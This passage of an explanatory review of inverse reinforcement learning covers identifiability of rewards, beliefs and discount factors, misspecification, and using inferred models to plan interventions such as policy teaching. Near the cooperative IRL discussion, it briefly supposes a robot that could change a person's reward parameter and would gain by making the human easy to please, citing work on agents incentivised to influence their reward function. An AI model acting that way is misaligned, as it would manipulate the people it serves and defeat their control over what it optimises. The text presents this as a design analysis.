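$$\pi(a \mid b) \propto \pi_0(a)\, \exp\big(Q(b,a)/\sigma\big), \qquad \hat P(M \mid b,a) \propto P(M)\, \exp\big(K(b,a,M)/\kappa\big)$$

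The first formula is softmax choice with a default policy π₀, such as a clinical guideline. A doctor with a small σ is flexible and departs from the default whenever another action looks better.

The second formula describes optimism. M is a possible account of how the illness and the tests work, P(M) is the probability an unbiased person would give it, and K is how well things would turn out if it were true. The doctor gives too much weight to accounts under which things go well when κ is small and positive, and is nearly neutral when κ is very large. The third feature, adaptivity, measures how readily surprising evidence changes the doctor's beliefs.

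Jarrett and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated diagnosis problem. Half the patients are ill, and each test is right 70% of the time and has a reward of −1. A correct diagnosis has a reward of 10, and a wrong one has a reward of −36. After two positive tests, a patient is 84% likely to be ill, so diagnosing the illness has an expected reward of 2.9. With γ at 0.95, continuing to test has an expected value of about 3.2, so an unbiased doctor waits for a third positive test, which raises the probability of illness to 93%.

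Two kinds of biased doctor stop after the second test. An optimistic doctor overestimates how much the tests reveal, and so becomes too confident too soon. A doctor with low adaptivity judges the evidence correctly but needs less of it before making a diagnosis. Inverse bounded rational control could distinguish the two using 1,000 simulated records, but Bayesian IRL could not. It inferred that one doctor considered a wrong diagnosis 2.7 times as bad as a correct one was good, and the other 2.6 times, when the true ratio was 3.6. It therefore attributed both biases to caring too little about mistakes, although both doctors cared as much as they should. Better information about the tests might help the optimistic doctor, but it would not help the other.

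Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, where doctors chose whether to order brain scans. They set the cost of a scan at 1 and the reward for becoming more than 90% certain at 2.5. The estimate of κ was 3.86 for all patients, 602 for patients with a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. They conclude that doctors were less optimistic about patients at higher risk.

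The degree of optimism, 1/κ, is 0.26 for all patients and between 0.0004 and 0.002 for the three high-risk groups. Doctors therefore appear almost neutral in all three groups, and the groups' order means little. The results also depend on the chosen reward, so a doctor who gives scans a larger penalty than the investigators do might appear biased while acting sensibly on different values. Jarrett and colleagues describe such results as an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour and make no claim about how doctors actually think.

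### Fixing the planner and inferring beliefs and rewards

Neuroscientists have mainly taken the remaining approach, which assumes that a person or animal plans well but may misunderstand the task. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) applies it to an animal looking for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a coloured light on each box is an unreliable sign of whether there is food inside. The animal can open a box, walk to the other one or rest.

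The animal has to keep track of how likely each box is to contain food. After taking action a and seeing a hint o, it updates its belief b to

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

O is how likely the animal thinks the hint would be in state s′, and T̂ is the transition model it believes. If the animal is wrong about either, its beliefs will be wrong even though it updates them correctly. Suppose that food appears in an empty box with probability 0.15 per step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the animal believes the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. If we ignore the light, the true chance of food five steps after the animal empties the box is 50%, but the animal thinks it is 55%.

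An observer sees the hints and the animal's actions but not its beliefs. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate its belief at each moment from their current guess at its assumptions and costs, adjust that guess to make the animal's actions more probable, and repeat.

They tested this on a simulated animal with the false assumptions above. From 5,000 time steps, the method recovered the animal's assumptions and costs fairly well, but with some errors. It overestimated how often the animal expected food to appear, underestimated how often it expected food to disappear, and compensated by overestimating how unpleasant it found opening a box. A second animal simulated with the inferred values behaved almost exactly like the first, because the errors about beliefs and rewards largely cancelled out. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce such errors.

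Later work extended the method to continuous movement. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) trains a family of optimal controllers in advance, covering many possible assumptions and costs, then looks for the one that best explains the behaviour. Its tests also used a simulated agent. Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, applied inverse rational control to monkeys steering with a joystick towards a target that appeared only briefly.

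*Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation* (Chen, Noel and colleagues, 2024) used a similar task in virtual reality with 14 autistic and 25 non-autistic people. Participants had to work out their position from the apparent motion of the ground. The unknowns included how strongly people thought the joystick turned them, how noisy they thought their movements and vision were, and how effortful they found moving the joystick.

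The fitted models reproduced people's paths, including the more curved paths of the autistic participants. For any single unknown, the difference between the groups was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. A weighted combination of the unknowns separated the groups better, and the assumed effect of the joystick on turning contributed most.

It is hard to know how much to conclude from this, because Chen and colleagues chose the combination because it separated these 39 people and do not report whether it would separate new participants. The best combination of several measurements will nearly always separate two small groups better than any single measurement does, even if the groups don't really differ. Researchers would also need separate evidence that the inferred beliefs are real, such as participants' own estimates of how far they had turned.

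## Why can different rewards, beliefs and discount factors fit the same behaviour?

Different rewards, beliefs and discount factors can fit the same behaviour because a policy has fewer free numbers than the decision problem behind it. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. A reward function has |S||A|, which is |S| more than the policy has. The person's believed transitions add another |S||A|(|S| − 1), and the discount factor adds one.

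The model of the physiotherapy patient who is ten sessions from recovery has two actions and 12 states: 11 stages of progress and one for having given up. A perfect record of the patient's behaviour would supply 12 numbers, one for each state, but the observer wants to infer 24 rewards, 264 believed probabilities and γ. Watching for longer makes the estimates of those 12 numbers more accurate but doesn't add any new ones.

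### Potential shaping

The problem remains even if the observer knows γ, σ and T, and knows that the person believes T. Under softmax choice, σ log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives the reward:

$$R(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The record shows π but not V. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that V can be any function. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward function, and a person with that reward would behave as the record shows. The |S| missing numbers are therefore the values of the states. A choice depends on the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of what it leads to, and the record doesn't show how much of that sum comes from each.

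If we replace V with V − h, where h is any function of the state, the formula gives a new reward:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

This change is called potential shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999. At each step the person gains γ times h of the next state and loses h of the present one. Over a whole path, each gain cancels the following loss:

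$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\gamma h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\big] = -h(s_0)$$

Every plan's total changes by the same amount, which depends only on where the person starts, so the ranking of the plans stays the same.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. In state X, a person can stay, for a reward of 0, or go to state Y, for a reward of −1. Y gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, so it is worth 10. Going is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, while staying for one step and then going is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so going immediately is better by 0.8.

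Now let h(X) be 0 and h(Y) be 10. The reward for staying in X is 0, the reward for going to Y is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the reward for each step in Y is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Going immediately is worth 8 and waiting a step first is worth 7.2, so going immediately is still better by 0.8.

X could be an injured shoulder, Y a healthy one, and going a treatment. A patient with the original reward dislikes the treatment but wants the healthy shoulder, while a patient with the shaped reward enjoys the treatment and gets nothing from the healthy shoulder. They behave identically while the treatment works. If it stops working, so that going leads back to X, the patient who dislikes it should stay, but the one who enjoys it should keep going, collecting a reward of 8 each time.

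Different beliefs and discount factors produce still more explanations of the same choice. All four people in this table prefer going by 0.8 in the original situation, and staying pays each of them 0:

| Person | Reward for going | Reward in Y | γ | Believed chance that going reaches Y | Best action if going leads back to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants Y | −1 | 1 | 0.9 | 100% | Stay |
| Enjoys going | 8 | 0 | 0.9 | 100% | Go |
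| Short-sighted | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% | Go |
| Doubtful | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 50% | Stay |

(The last column assumes that everyone knows about the change. The calculations leave out noise, which would alter the numbers slightly.)

Potential shaping causes no problems in the environment where the observer collected the record. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order only if they differ by shaping, by a positive multiple, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward. An observer who has the right γ, T and softmax model will always infer a reward that ranks policies in the same order as the person's true reward. The remaining ambiguity starts to matter when something changes, for example through an intervention.

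### When the planner is unknown too

The ambiguity is much worse if the observer doesn't know how the person turns rewards into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The one-line proof defines a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward is.

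They also construct three explanations that fit any behaviour whatsoever. Applied to the patient who skips sessions, they are:

- The patient wants nothing. Every reward is zero, and the planner just carries out the observed policy.
- The patient is perfectly rational. Each action the patient takes has a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and the planner picks the highest immediate reward. Every missed session was exactly what the patient wanted.
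- The patient is perfectly irrational. Each action the patient takes has a reward of −1, every other action has a reward of 0, and the planner picks the lowest. Every missed session was a mistake, and so was every session the patient attended.

Someone trying to help would act very differently depending on which of these they believed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem showing that a helper who cannot rule out any reward function has no safe option. Whatever the helper does, the loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

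Watching the patient in more situations may not help, because a planner that just returns the observed policy can do so in every situation. Scientists usually prefer simpler explanations to contrived ones like this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that preferring simpler explanations does not lead to the right one.

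They argue that a program for any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy, because the policy can be computed from the planner and reward. Each of the three contrived explanations consists of the policy plus a few extra lines, so all three are close to the shortest possible. A sensible explanation, by contrast, has to include a lot of detail about human biases. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to give the strength of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

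The second step is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. An explanation can be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If wants and biases produce people's behaviour, a program that includes them might be shorter than any that leaves them out. Reasoning similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's would also suggest that simplicity cannot distinguish the laws of physics from the starting conditions of the universe, since one could write all of history into the starting conditions.

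However, one part of their result does not depend on the conjecture. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, then the reward with its sign reversed, paired with a planner that treats every reward as its negative, produces the same behaviour. The programs for the two pairs have nearly the same length, so even if simplicity led us to the right kind of explanation, it would give us almost no reason to think that the patient wants to recover rather than to stay injured.

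Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share many of them. Shah and colleagues made such an assumption when they initialised their learned planner to act almost optimally.

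A patient's own statements are also evidence, but interpreting them also requires an assumption. Speaking is an action, so the theorem applies to it too, and a sufficiently strange planner could make someone say the opposite of what they want. The assumption that patients usually mean what they say about their goals is modest, and a physiotherapist could hardly work without it. Judgements about which actions are mistakes are less reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions.

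### What makes the reward identifiable

If we do assume softmax choice, with γ and the person's beliefs known, there are two main ways to remove the remaining ambiguity.

One way to determine the rewards is to know the reward for a single action in every state. For that action, V is the only unknown in the formula for R. This gives one equation per state, which is enough to find V and then every other reward. The earlier calculation for a patient with a known γ did this by setting the reward for skipping to zero. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, and calls the action with the known reward an anchor.

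The anchor has to be correct. Setting an unknown reward to zero is a claim about the person, not a harmless convention. In the example with X and Y, an observer who knows that staying has a reward of 0 but wrongly assumes that Y does too will infer a reward of 8 for going. This is the shaped reward, so the observer will conclude that the patient enjoys the treatment.

The other way is to observe the same person in two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward stays the same while the transitions or the discount factor change enough, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere. We can see how this works by watching the person in X both when going leads to Y and when it leads back to X. How often they choose each action shows the size of the gap between the two:

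1. When going leads back to X, both actions have the same future, so the gap is purely a difference in immediate reward. The observer finds that going pays 1 less than staying.
2. When going leads to Y, it wins by 0.8. Since it pays 1 less now, the future it leads to must be worth 1.8 more. Dividing by γ, Y is worth 2 more than X.
3. A value of 2 more implies that Y pays (1 − γ) × 2 = 0.2 more per step than X yields on average. Going adds 0.8 to the yield of staying, so Y pays 1 more than staying does.

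The observer has now recovered the original rewards of 0, −1 and 1, up to an added constant. The shaped reward no longer fits, because it would have made the person keep going in the new environment. Recovering the rewards this precisely depends on noise in the person's choices, because perfectly consistent choices would show only which action the person preferred in each environment.

Changing γ instead of the transitions would also work in this example if the observer knows both values of γ. In practice, this usually means comparing two people and assuming they have the same rewards.

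Sometimes no reward function fits both policies. The observer then knows that an assumption is wrong, though not which one. The person's rewards may have changed along with the environment, or the person may not have noticed that the environment changed. A patient who doesn't know that a treatment has stopped working will continue it, and an observer who assumes the patient's beliefs are accurate will conclude that the patient enjoys it. Cao and colleagues point out that two environments can differ enough to identify the reward in theory, but be so similar in practice that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

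A known deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. If the rewards stay constant over time and the observer knows the reward at the end, how behaviour changes as the end approaches may be enough to determine the rest. For this to work, different sequences of actions must lead the person to spend their time in sufficiently different states.

### Choosing which environments to observe

The two-environment result leaves open which environments to use. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the observer chooses from a fixed set of environments with different transitions, watches the person act in the chosen one, updates the estimated reward and chooses again.

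Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment P, it calculates a matrix $\mathcal{H}_P$, which measures how much the person's behaviour in P would change if the reward weights changed. A change in the reward that would make no difference to behaviour in P, such as potential shaping, contributes zero. Adding up these matrices for the environments observed so far gives $\mathcal{H}_k$, the information already collected. The value of observing P next is then

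$$g_k(P) = \big\| \mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\, \mathcal{H}_P\, \mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2} \big\|$$

This number is large when P would reveal something about the reward that the earlier environments did not. If $\mathcal{H}_k$ has no inverse, the method uses a generalised inverse. The experiments used a closely related measure. Because $\mathcal{H}_P$ depends on the unknown reward, the observer first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate before starting to choose among them.

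Villin and colleagues prove that, after this warm-up, the loss from using the inferred reward in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on the number of environments. In a new environment, there may also be an error that no amount of data removes, because it can depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

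In one experiment, a simulated person moved through mazes with three goals of different value, and the observer could choose among 100 layouts. When the observer chose actively from the start, without the warm-up, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when cycling through the mazes. It often chose unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the person wanders evenly, which shows that all the ordinary squares are equally rewarding.

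The benefit of active choice depends on how the available environments differ. In tests with ten randomly generated environments, it gave no advantage when all of them revealed the same information. When the environments differed unevenly, Villin and colleagues measured the worst loss across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The loss was 0.126 for active choice without a warm-up, 0.136 for active choice with one, 0.196 for cycling through the environments and 0.244 for observing a single environment. The version without a warm-up did best even though the guarantee does not cover it, so the theory is probably too conservative.

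The people in these tests were simulated softmax planners who always knew how the current environment worked. The method suits settings where the environment is easy to change, such as a robotics laboratory that can alter the friction of an object. A physiotherapist cannot remove the benefits of exercise for a month to find out whether a patient enjoys exercising, but could use the same idea on a smaller scale by offering choices between programmes with different outcomes.

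### When the assumed model of the person is wrong

All these ways of restoring identification require a correct model of how the person chooses, and real people do not follow any of the standard models exactly. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the assumed model an observer with unlimited data can tolerate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Of the models studied, Boltzmann-rational choice tolerates the most error. It is a softmax in which the person values each action as though they will choose optimally from the next step on. An observer who assumes this model will infer a reward with the right optimal policy even if the person chooses differently, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. Under both this model and the soft Bellman model, the amount of noise is the only thing the observer can get wrong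 and still rank every policy correctly. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee against any error.

No standard model guarantees the correct optimal policy if the observer has the wrong γ or transitions. Skalse and Abate found the result for γ surprising, because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. In 2022 they expected that a small error would usually do little damage, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small error in γ or the transitions does not guarantee a small error in the reward.

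In the example with X and Y, suppose the true γ is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. One reward function that fits the behaviour assigns 0 to staying, about 816 to going and −100 to every step in Y. With γ at 0.89, going is worth 816 − 809 = 7, so it is the best action. With γ at 0.9, going is worth 816 − 900 = −84, so staying is best. An error of 0.01 in γ can therefore lead the observer to infer a reward whose best policy, under the true γ, is the opposite of the right one.

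Skalse and Abate measure such errors with a distance that reflects how reward functions rank policies. Subtracting one reward function from the other wouldn't do this, because multiplying a reward by a thousand changes it a lot without changing the ranking, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. So for each reward function, they take the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping or by moving reward between outcomes, and rescale it to length 1. Half the distance between the two results is 0 if the reward functions rank every policy the same way, and at most 1. By this measure, they find that very mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

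These are worst cases. It is implausible that a patient would get 816 units from a treatment and then lose 100 a day forever, and an observer with sensible prior beliefs about rewards would reject this explanation. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold when the observer knows that the reward belongs to a restricted class. The data alone can't rule out these worst cases, but the results don't show how large the errors would typically be.

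Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations to study typical errors. They created different kinds of irrational people by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, replacing T with more favourable probabilities gives an optimist, and stopping the calculation after a few steps gives a short-sighted planner. They then inferred each person's reward by Bayes' rule, assuming either the correct model of the person or Boltzmann-rational choice, and measured the posterior probability of the true reward.

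Wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rational choice could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. This does not contradict the tolerance that Skalse and Abate proved, because a short-sighted person may take the wrong action most of the time. In one small grid, a short-sighted person went to a nearby reward because a larger one was too far away for them to consider. The observer who assumed Boltzmann-rational choice concluded that the nearby reward was almost as large.

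With the correct model, however, irrational people were often easier to learn from than rational ones. In small random environments, this was true of every kind of irrationality tested except one based on loss aversion, at least for some degree of the bias. In a driving simulation, a rational driver merged between two cars whether they cared a lot or a little about speed, so the observer learned almost nothing about that preference. The observer could learn more from a short-sighted driver, who merged if they cared little about speed but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. The observer needed 1.39 units of information to distinguish four possible rewards, and gained 0.70 from a driver who planned three steps ahead but 0.004 from one who planned seven.

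This does not mean that people's actual biases help inference on balance, because Chan and colleagues tried many degrees of each bias, and some made inference harder. For practical use, it matters more that the observer's model did not have to be exact. An observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. So did one who attributed a person's short-sightedness to a low γ when the person actually looked only a few steps ahead.

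Chan and colleagues explain that they did not test this on real people because scoring an inference requires knowing what the person really wants. Finding that out requires an assumption about how the person's choices or answers relate to their wants, and the experiment will not reveal if that assumption is wrong.

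## Why does a model that explains behaviour not say how to change it?

If a physiotherapist overcame all of these difficulties and knew a patient's rewards, beliefs and discount factor exactly, they could explain every missed session and predict the next one. To choose a treatment, they would still need to know other things, such as whether anything can raise this patient's discount factor, by how much and at what cost.

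Because of this gap, Nofshin and colleagues say that IRL "does not intervene" on the maladapted parts of a person's MDP. They call an MDP maladapted if its best policy does not reach the person's stated goal, as with the patient whose low γ makes skipping optimal. They add that the systems that do intervene have changed only people's rewards or states.

The claim is true of all the inference methods described so far. It is less clear whether this is due to a limit of inference or only to what researchers chose to study.

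### Predicting, assisting and intervening

A system can use an inferred model to predict or imitate a person, as Google Maps does when it recommends the routes that travellers tend to choose. It can also assist the person by acting on the world for them, as Reddy and colleagues' system did when it fired the spacecraft's thrusters to produce the movement the player expected. Or it can intervene, which means changing the person's own R, T or γ so that they choose differently. (The T in question is the one the person believes.)

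Standard IRL includes no actions by the observer. Researchers usually give the inferred reward to a robot or program to maximise, so it becomes the measure of success. If the inferred reward implies that a patient minds exercise more than they value recovery, a robot trained on it will learn to skip exercise.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an observer that acts as well as watches. It describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. In one example, a person wants coffee in the morning, and the robot should learn to get coffee for the person without coming to want coffee for itself.

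The game starts with a randomly chosen world state s and reward parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Only the human sees θ. At each step, the human takes an action aʰ and the robot takes an action aʳ. Both receive the reward R(s, aʰ, aʳ; θ), and the next state follows the probabilities T(s′ | s, aʰ, aʳ). The robot can therefore make the coffee or save the human some effort, but it cannot change θ, which is fixed throughout the game, or the discount factor γ, which is a single constant for both players.

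In this game, the human teaches the robot, which changes the robot's beliefs but not what the human wants. In one example, a person makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would take this as a clear preference for paperclips and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, their two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot learns that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

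No action in the game corresponds to correcting a patient's belief or making a patient less short-sighted. The human in the game already knows how the world works, so there is no false belief to correct. If the discount factor γ is low, the robot plans with the same low γ and also ranks skipping as best.

The boundary is less sharp for rewards. We can describe a payment for exercising either as an addition to the patient's reward function or, if that function always included money, as a change in the world. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, and the game allows the second, but it has no similar way to describe a change in γ.

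It also makes sense to keep θ out of the robot's control, because a robot that earned the human's reward and could change θ might do best by making the human easy to please. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows the causal structure of several such settings. Its diagram of the cooperative game has one fixed reward parameter. In another diagram, the reward function can change at each step, which gives the agent an incentive to influence that function instead of improving the state of the world. The reward function there is the agent's own, but the incentive would be the same if it were a person's. A system that changes people's rewards therefore needs a goal that doesn't change when those rewards do.

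### Three patients who skip

An invented example shows why an intervention has to fit the person. Each exercise session costs a patient effort c today and brings a benefit of 16 three steps later, if it works. The patient believes that it works with probability p, and so exercises if

$$p \times \gamma^3 \times 16 > c$$

Ana, Ben and Cleo all skip the session. Ana has a γ of 0.5, is certain that the session works, and finds it mildly unpleasant (c = 3). Ben has a γ of 0.9 and is also certain that it works, but finds it very unpleasant (c = 15). Cleo has Ben's γ of 0.9 and Ana's c of 3, but thinks the session has only a 15% chance of working.

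The physiotherapist can try three interventions. One raises γ by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.95. Another makes the session gentler and cuts c by a quarter. The last gives the patient convincing evidence that the session works, which corrects p to 1. The table compares the benefit as the patient sees it with the effort:

| Patient | No intervention | Raise γ | Cut effort | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
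| Ana | 2.0 < 3, skips | 3.5 > 3, exercises | 2.0 < 2.25, skips | 2.0 < 3, skips |
| Ben | 11.7 < 15, skips | 13.7 < 15, skips | 11.7 > 11.25, exercises | 11.7 < 15, skips |
| Cleo | 1.7 < 3, skips | 2.1 < 3, skips | 1.7 < 2.25, skips | 11.7 > 3, exercises |

Each intervention changes the behaviour of exactly one patient. An observer cannot tell the patients apart, because they all skip exercise every day. Noise would help a little. With σ at 1, Ana would exercise on 27% of days, Cleo on 22% and Ben on 3%, but many other combinations of γ, p and c would fit each percentage equally well.

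The physiotherapist can tell them apart by trying interventions. Two trials are always enough for a patient known to be like Ana, Ben or Cleo, because if both fail, the patient must be like the third.

Real patients would be harder to classify. Suppose a fourth patient, Dan, has a γ of 0.8, a p of 0.9 and a c of 8. He values the session at 7.4 and skips, but any of the three interventions would make him exercise. A successful intervention therefore doesn't prove that the quantity it changed was the main problem. A failed intervention can also mislead. If an attempt to raise Ana's γ increases it by only 0.05, she values the session at 2.7 and still skips, so the physiotherapist may wrongly conclude that impatience isn't the cause.

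### What has to be added to the inferred model

*Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (2026) states a general requirement for predicting what would happen under a change. The researcher has to specify how outcomes arise in the changed environment and which feature of them matters. For a system that intervenes on a person, this means adding at least five things to the inferred model:

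- Actions that alter the person's parameters. Nofshin and colleagues suggest exercises in which people imagine a future event as though it were happening now, which may raise γ, and badges or other rewards for effort.
- The size and duration of each effect. Nofshin and colleagues assume that an intervention lasts for one step, after which γ or the reward returns to its old value. Ana would then need help before every session, while Cleo might need convincing only once.
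- A goal that the system does not read off the behaviour. By Ana's own γ, a session brings 2 units of benefit for 3 of effort, so a system that served her inferred preferences would leave her alone.
- A cost for each intervention, in money, time or annoyance. Without one, the system might as well use every intervention every day.
- A plan for when to act. An intervention that is too weak when recovery is far away may work when it is closer.

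The need for a separate goal is greatest in Ana's case. Cleo's own rewards and discount factor favour exercising once her belief is accurate, and a gentler session leaves Ben better off by his own standards. But exercising leaves Ana 1 unit worse off when judged by her old γ of 0.5, and about 0.5 units better off when judged by her new γ of 0.6. The model gives no basis for choosing between these two values of γ, and whether it would be right to change her γ is an ethical question.

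Behavior Model RL, the framework that Nofshin and colleagues propose, supplies all five additions.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention without knowing the whole model

To plan an intervention, the physiotherapist needs only to predict its effect, which economists call a counterfactual. The earlier results on identification showed that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, but the physiotherapist doesn't need to know which model is true if every model that fits the record predicts the same effect.

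Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) study which counterfactuals are identified even when the model is not. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) cites their work as part of a growing literature that treats identifying counterfactuals as a separate question from identifying the model.

Potential shaping gives a simple example. Suppose R′ is a shaped version of the true reward R, so an observer who knows T and γ cannot tell them apart. If we add a known bonus b to both, then

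$$R'(s,a) + b(s,a) = \big[R(s,a) + b(s,a)\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The new rewards differ only by the same shaping, so people with these rewards will still behave identically. The observer can therefore predict the effect of the bonus without knowing which reward is true.

This does not work for every intervention. Recall the person who wants to reach state Y and the person who enjoys going there. Both have a γ of 0.9, and both prefer going now to waiting one step by 0.8. The next table shows how this preference changes under different interventions, leaving out noise:

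| Intervention | Wants Y | Enjoys going |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Add a bonus of 1 for going | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shrink the reward for going by a quarter, whether it is pleasant or unpleasant | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Raise γ to 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The bonus has the same effect on both people. Raising γ makes the person who wants Y keener to go now, but makes the person who enjoys going more willing to wait. If going means taking a treatment, making both people more patient will encourage one and discourage the other, and we can't tell from their past behaviour which is which.

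When γ is also unknown, fewer effects are predictable. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) notes that the data may then narrow a counterfactual only to a set of possible answers. Under softmax choice, the effect of an unexpected bonus for exercising today only is still easy to predict. The bonus adds b/σ to the log-odds of exercising and changes nothing else in the patient's calculation, so predicting its effect doesn't require knowing the patient's γ, beliefs or other rewards. If a patient like Cleo exercises on 22% of days with σ at 1, a bonus of 1.25 would raise this to 50% for the day. The physiotherapist would still have to find out what payment is worth 1.25 units to the patient, and could do so by trying one.

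The effect today of a bonus for every future session is harder to predict, because it depends on how much the patient cares about later payments. So how much a physiotherapist needs to infer depends on the intervention they are considering.

### Policy teaching

One could still object that inference stops short of intervention only because researchers choose to study a different problem. They could use an inferred reward to help plan an intervention, as economists routinely do. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car taxes mentioned earlier, which inferred owners' preferences and then simulated different taxes. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. These taxes change prices and not people's preferences, but the purpose of the model was to choose an intervention.

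*Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) is a closer counterexample from computer science, published sixteen years before Nofshin and colleagues' paper. Zhang and Parkes infer an agent's reward to change its behaviour with incentives, a problem they call policy teaching. For example, a teacher might want to use a limited number of gold stars to get a student to adopt certain study habits.

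Suppose first that the teacher knows the student's reward R. The teacher chooses a target policy π and looks for payments Δ, one for each state, that make it optimal. The payments cannot be negative, and their expected total must fit the budget. Ng and Russell's inequalities, which IRL uses to find rewards that explain a policy, now describe the rewards that would produce one:

$$(T_\pi - T_a)(I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1}(R + \Delta) \ge \varepsilon$$

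This inequality must hold for every alternative action a. The small margin ε makes the target strictly better than the alternatives. Because Δ enters the inequalities linearly, a linear program can find the cheapest payments that satisfy them.

If the teacher doesn't know R, Zhang and Parkes alternate between inferring it and intervening:

1. Use the observed behaviour to find all the reward functions that could explain it.
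2. Guess one of them for which some affordable payments would produce the target policy, and offer those payments.
3. If the student adopts the target policy, stop.
4. Otherwise, the student's new behaviour must be optimal for R + Δ. Add the inequalities this implies, which rule out the guess and others near it, and return to step 2.

If no suitable guess remains, no affordable payments will work.

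With only one unknown, this can finish after a single offer. Suppose a physiotherapist believes that a patient's effort exceeds the perceived benefit by between 0 and 8 units. The physiotherapist guesses the midpoint, 4, and offers slightly more than that for each session. If the patient refuses, the shortfall must be between 4 and 8, and the next guess is 6. Ana, Cleo and Ben have shortfalls of 1, 1.25 and 3.3, so all three would accept the first offer. The physiotherapist would change their behaviour without learning why any of them had been skipping sessions.

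With many states, guessing the centre of the remaining set of rewards guarantees that each failure removes at least 1/e (about 37%) of the set's volume, which limits the number of rounds. The limit is about 214 for a problem with 12 states, rewards of up to 20, a γ of 0.9 and an ε of 0.1. A more practical way of guessing took around ten rounds in simulations with up to 100 states, in which an advertiser tried to influence the design of a website.

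Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, study a harder version in which the interested party has no fixed target and wants whichever achievable behaviour benefits it most. In their simulations, parents offered a child incentives to come home from school instead of staying at the park. The best method of guessing needed fewer than seven rounds on average to find the best incentives within their budget and confirm that nothing better was possible.

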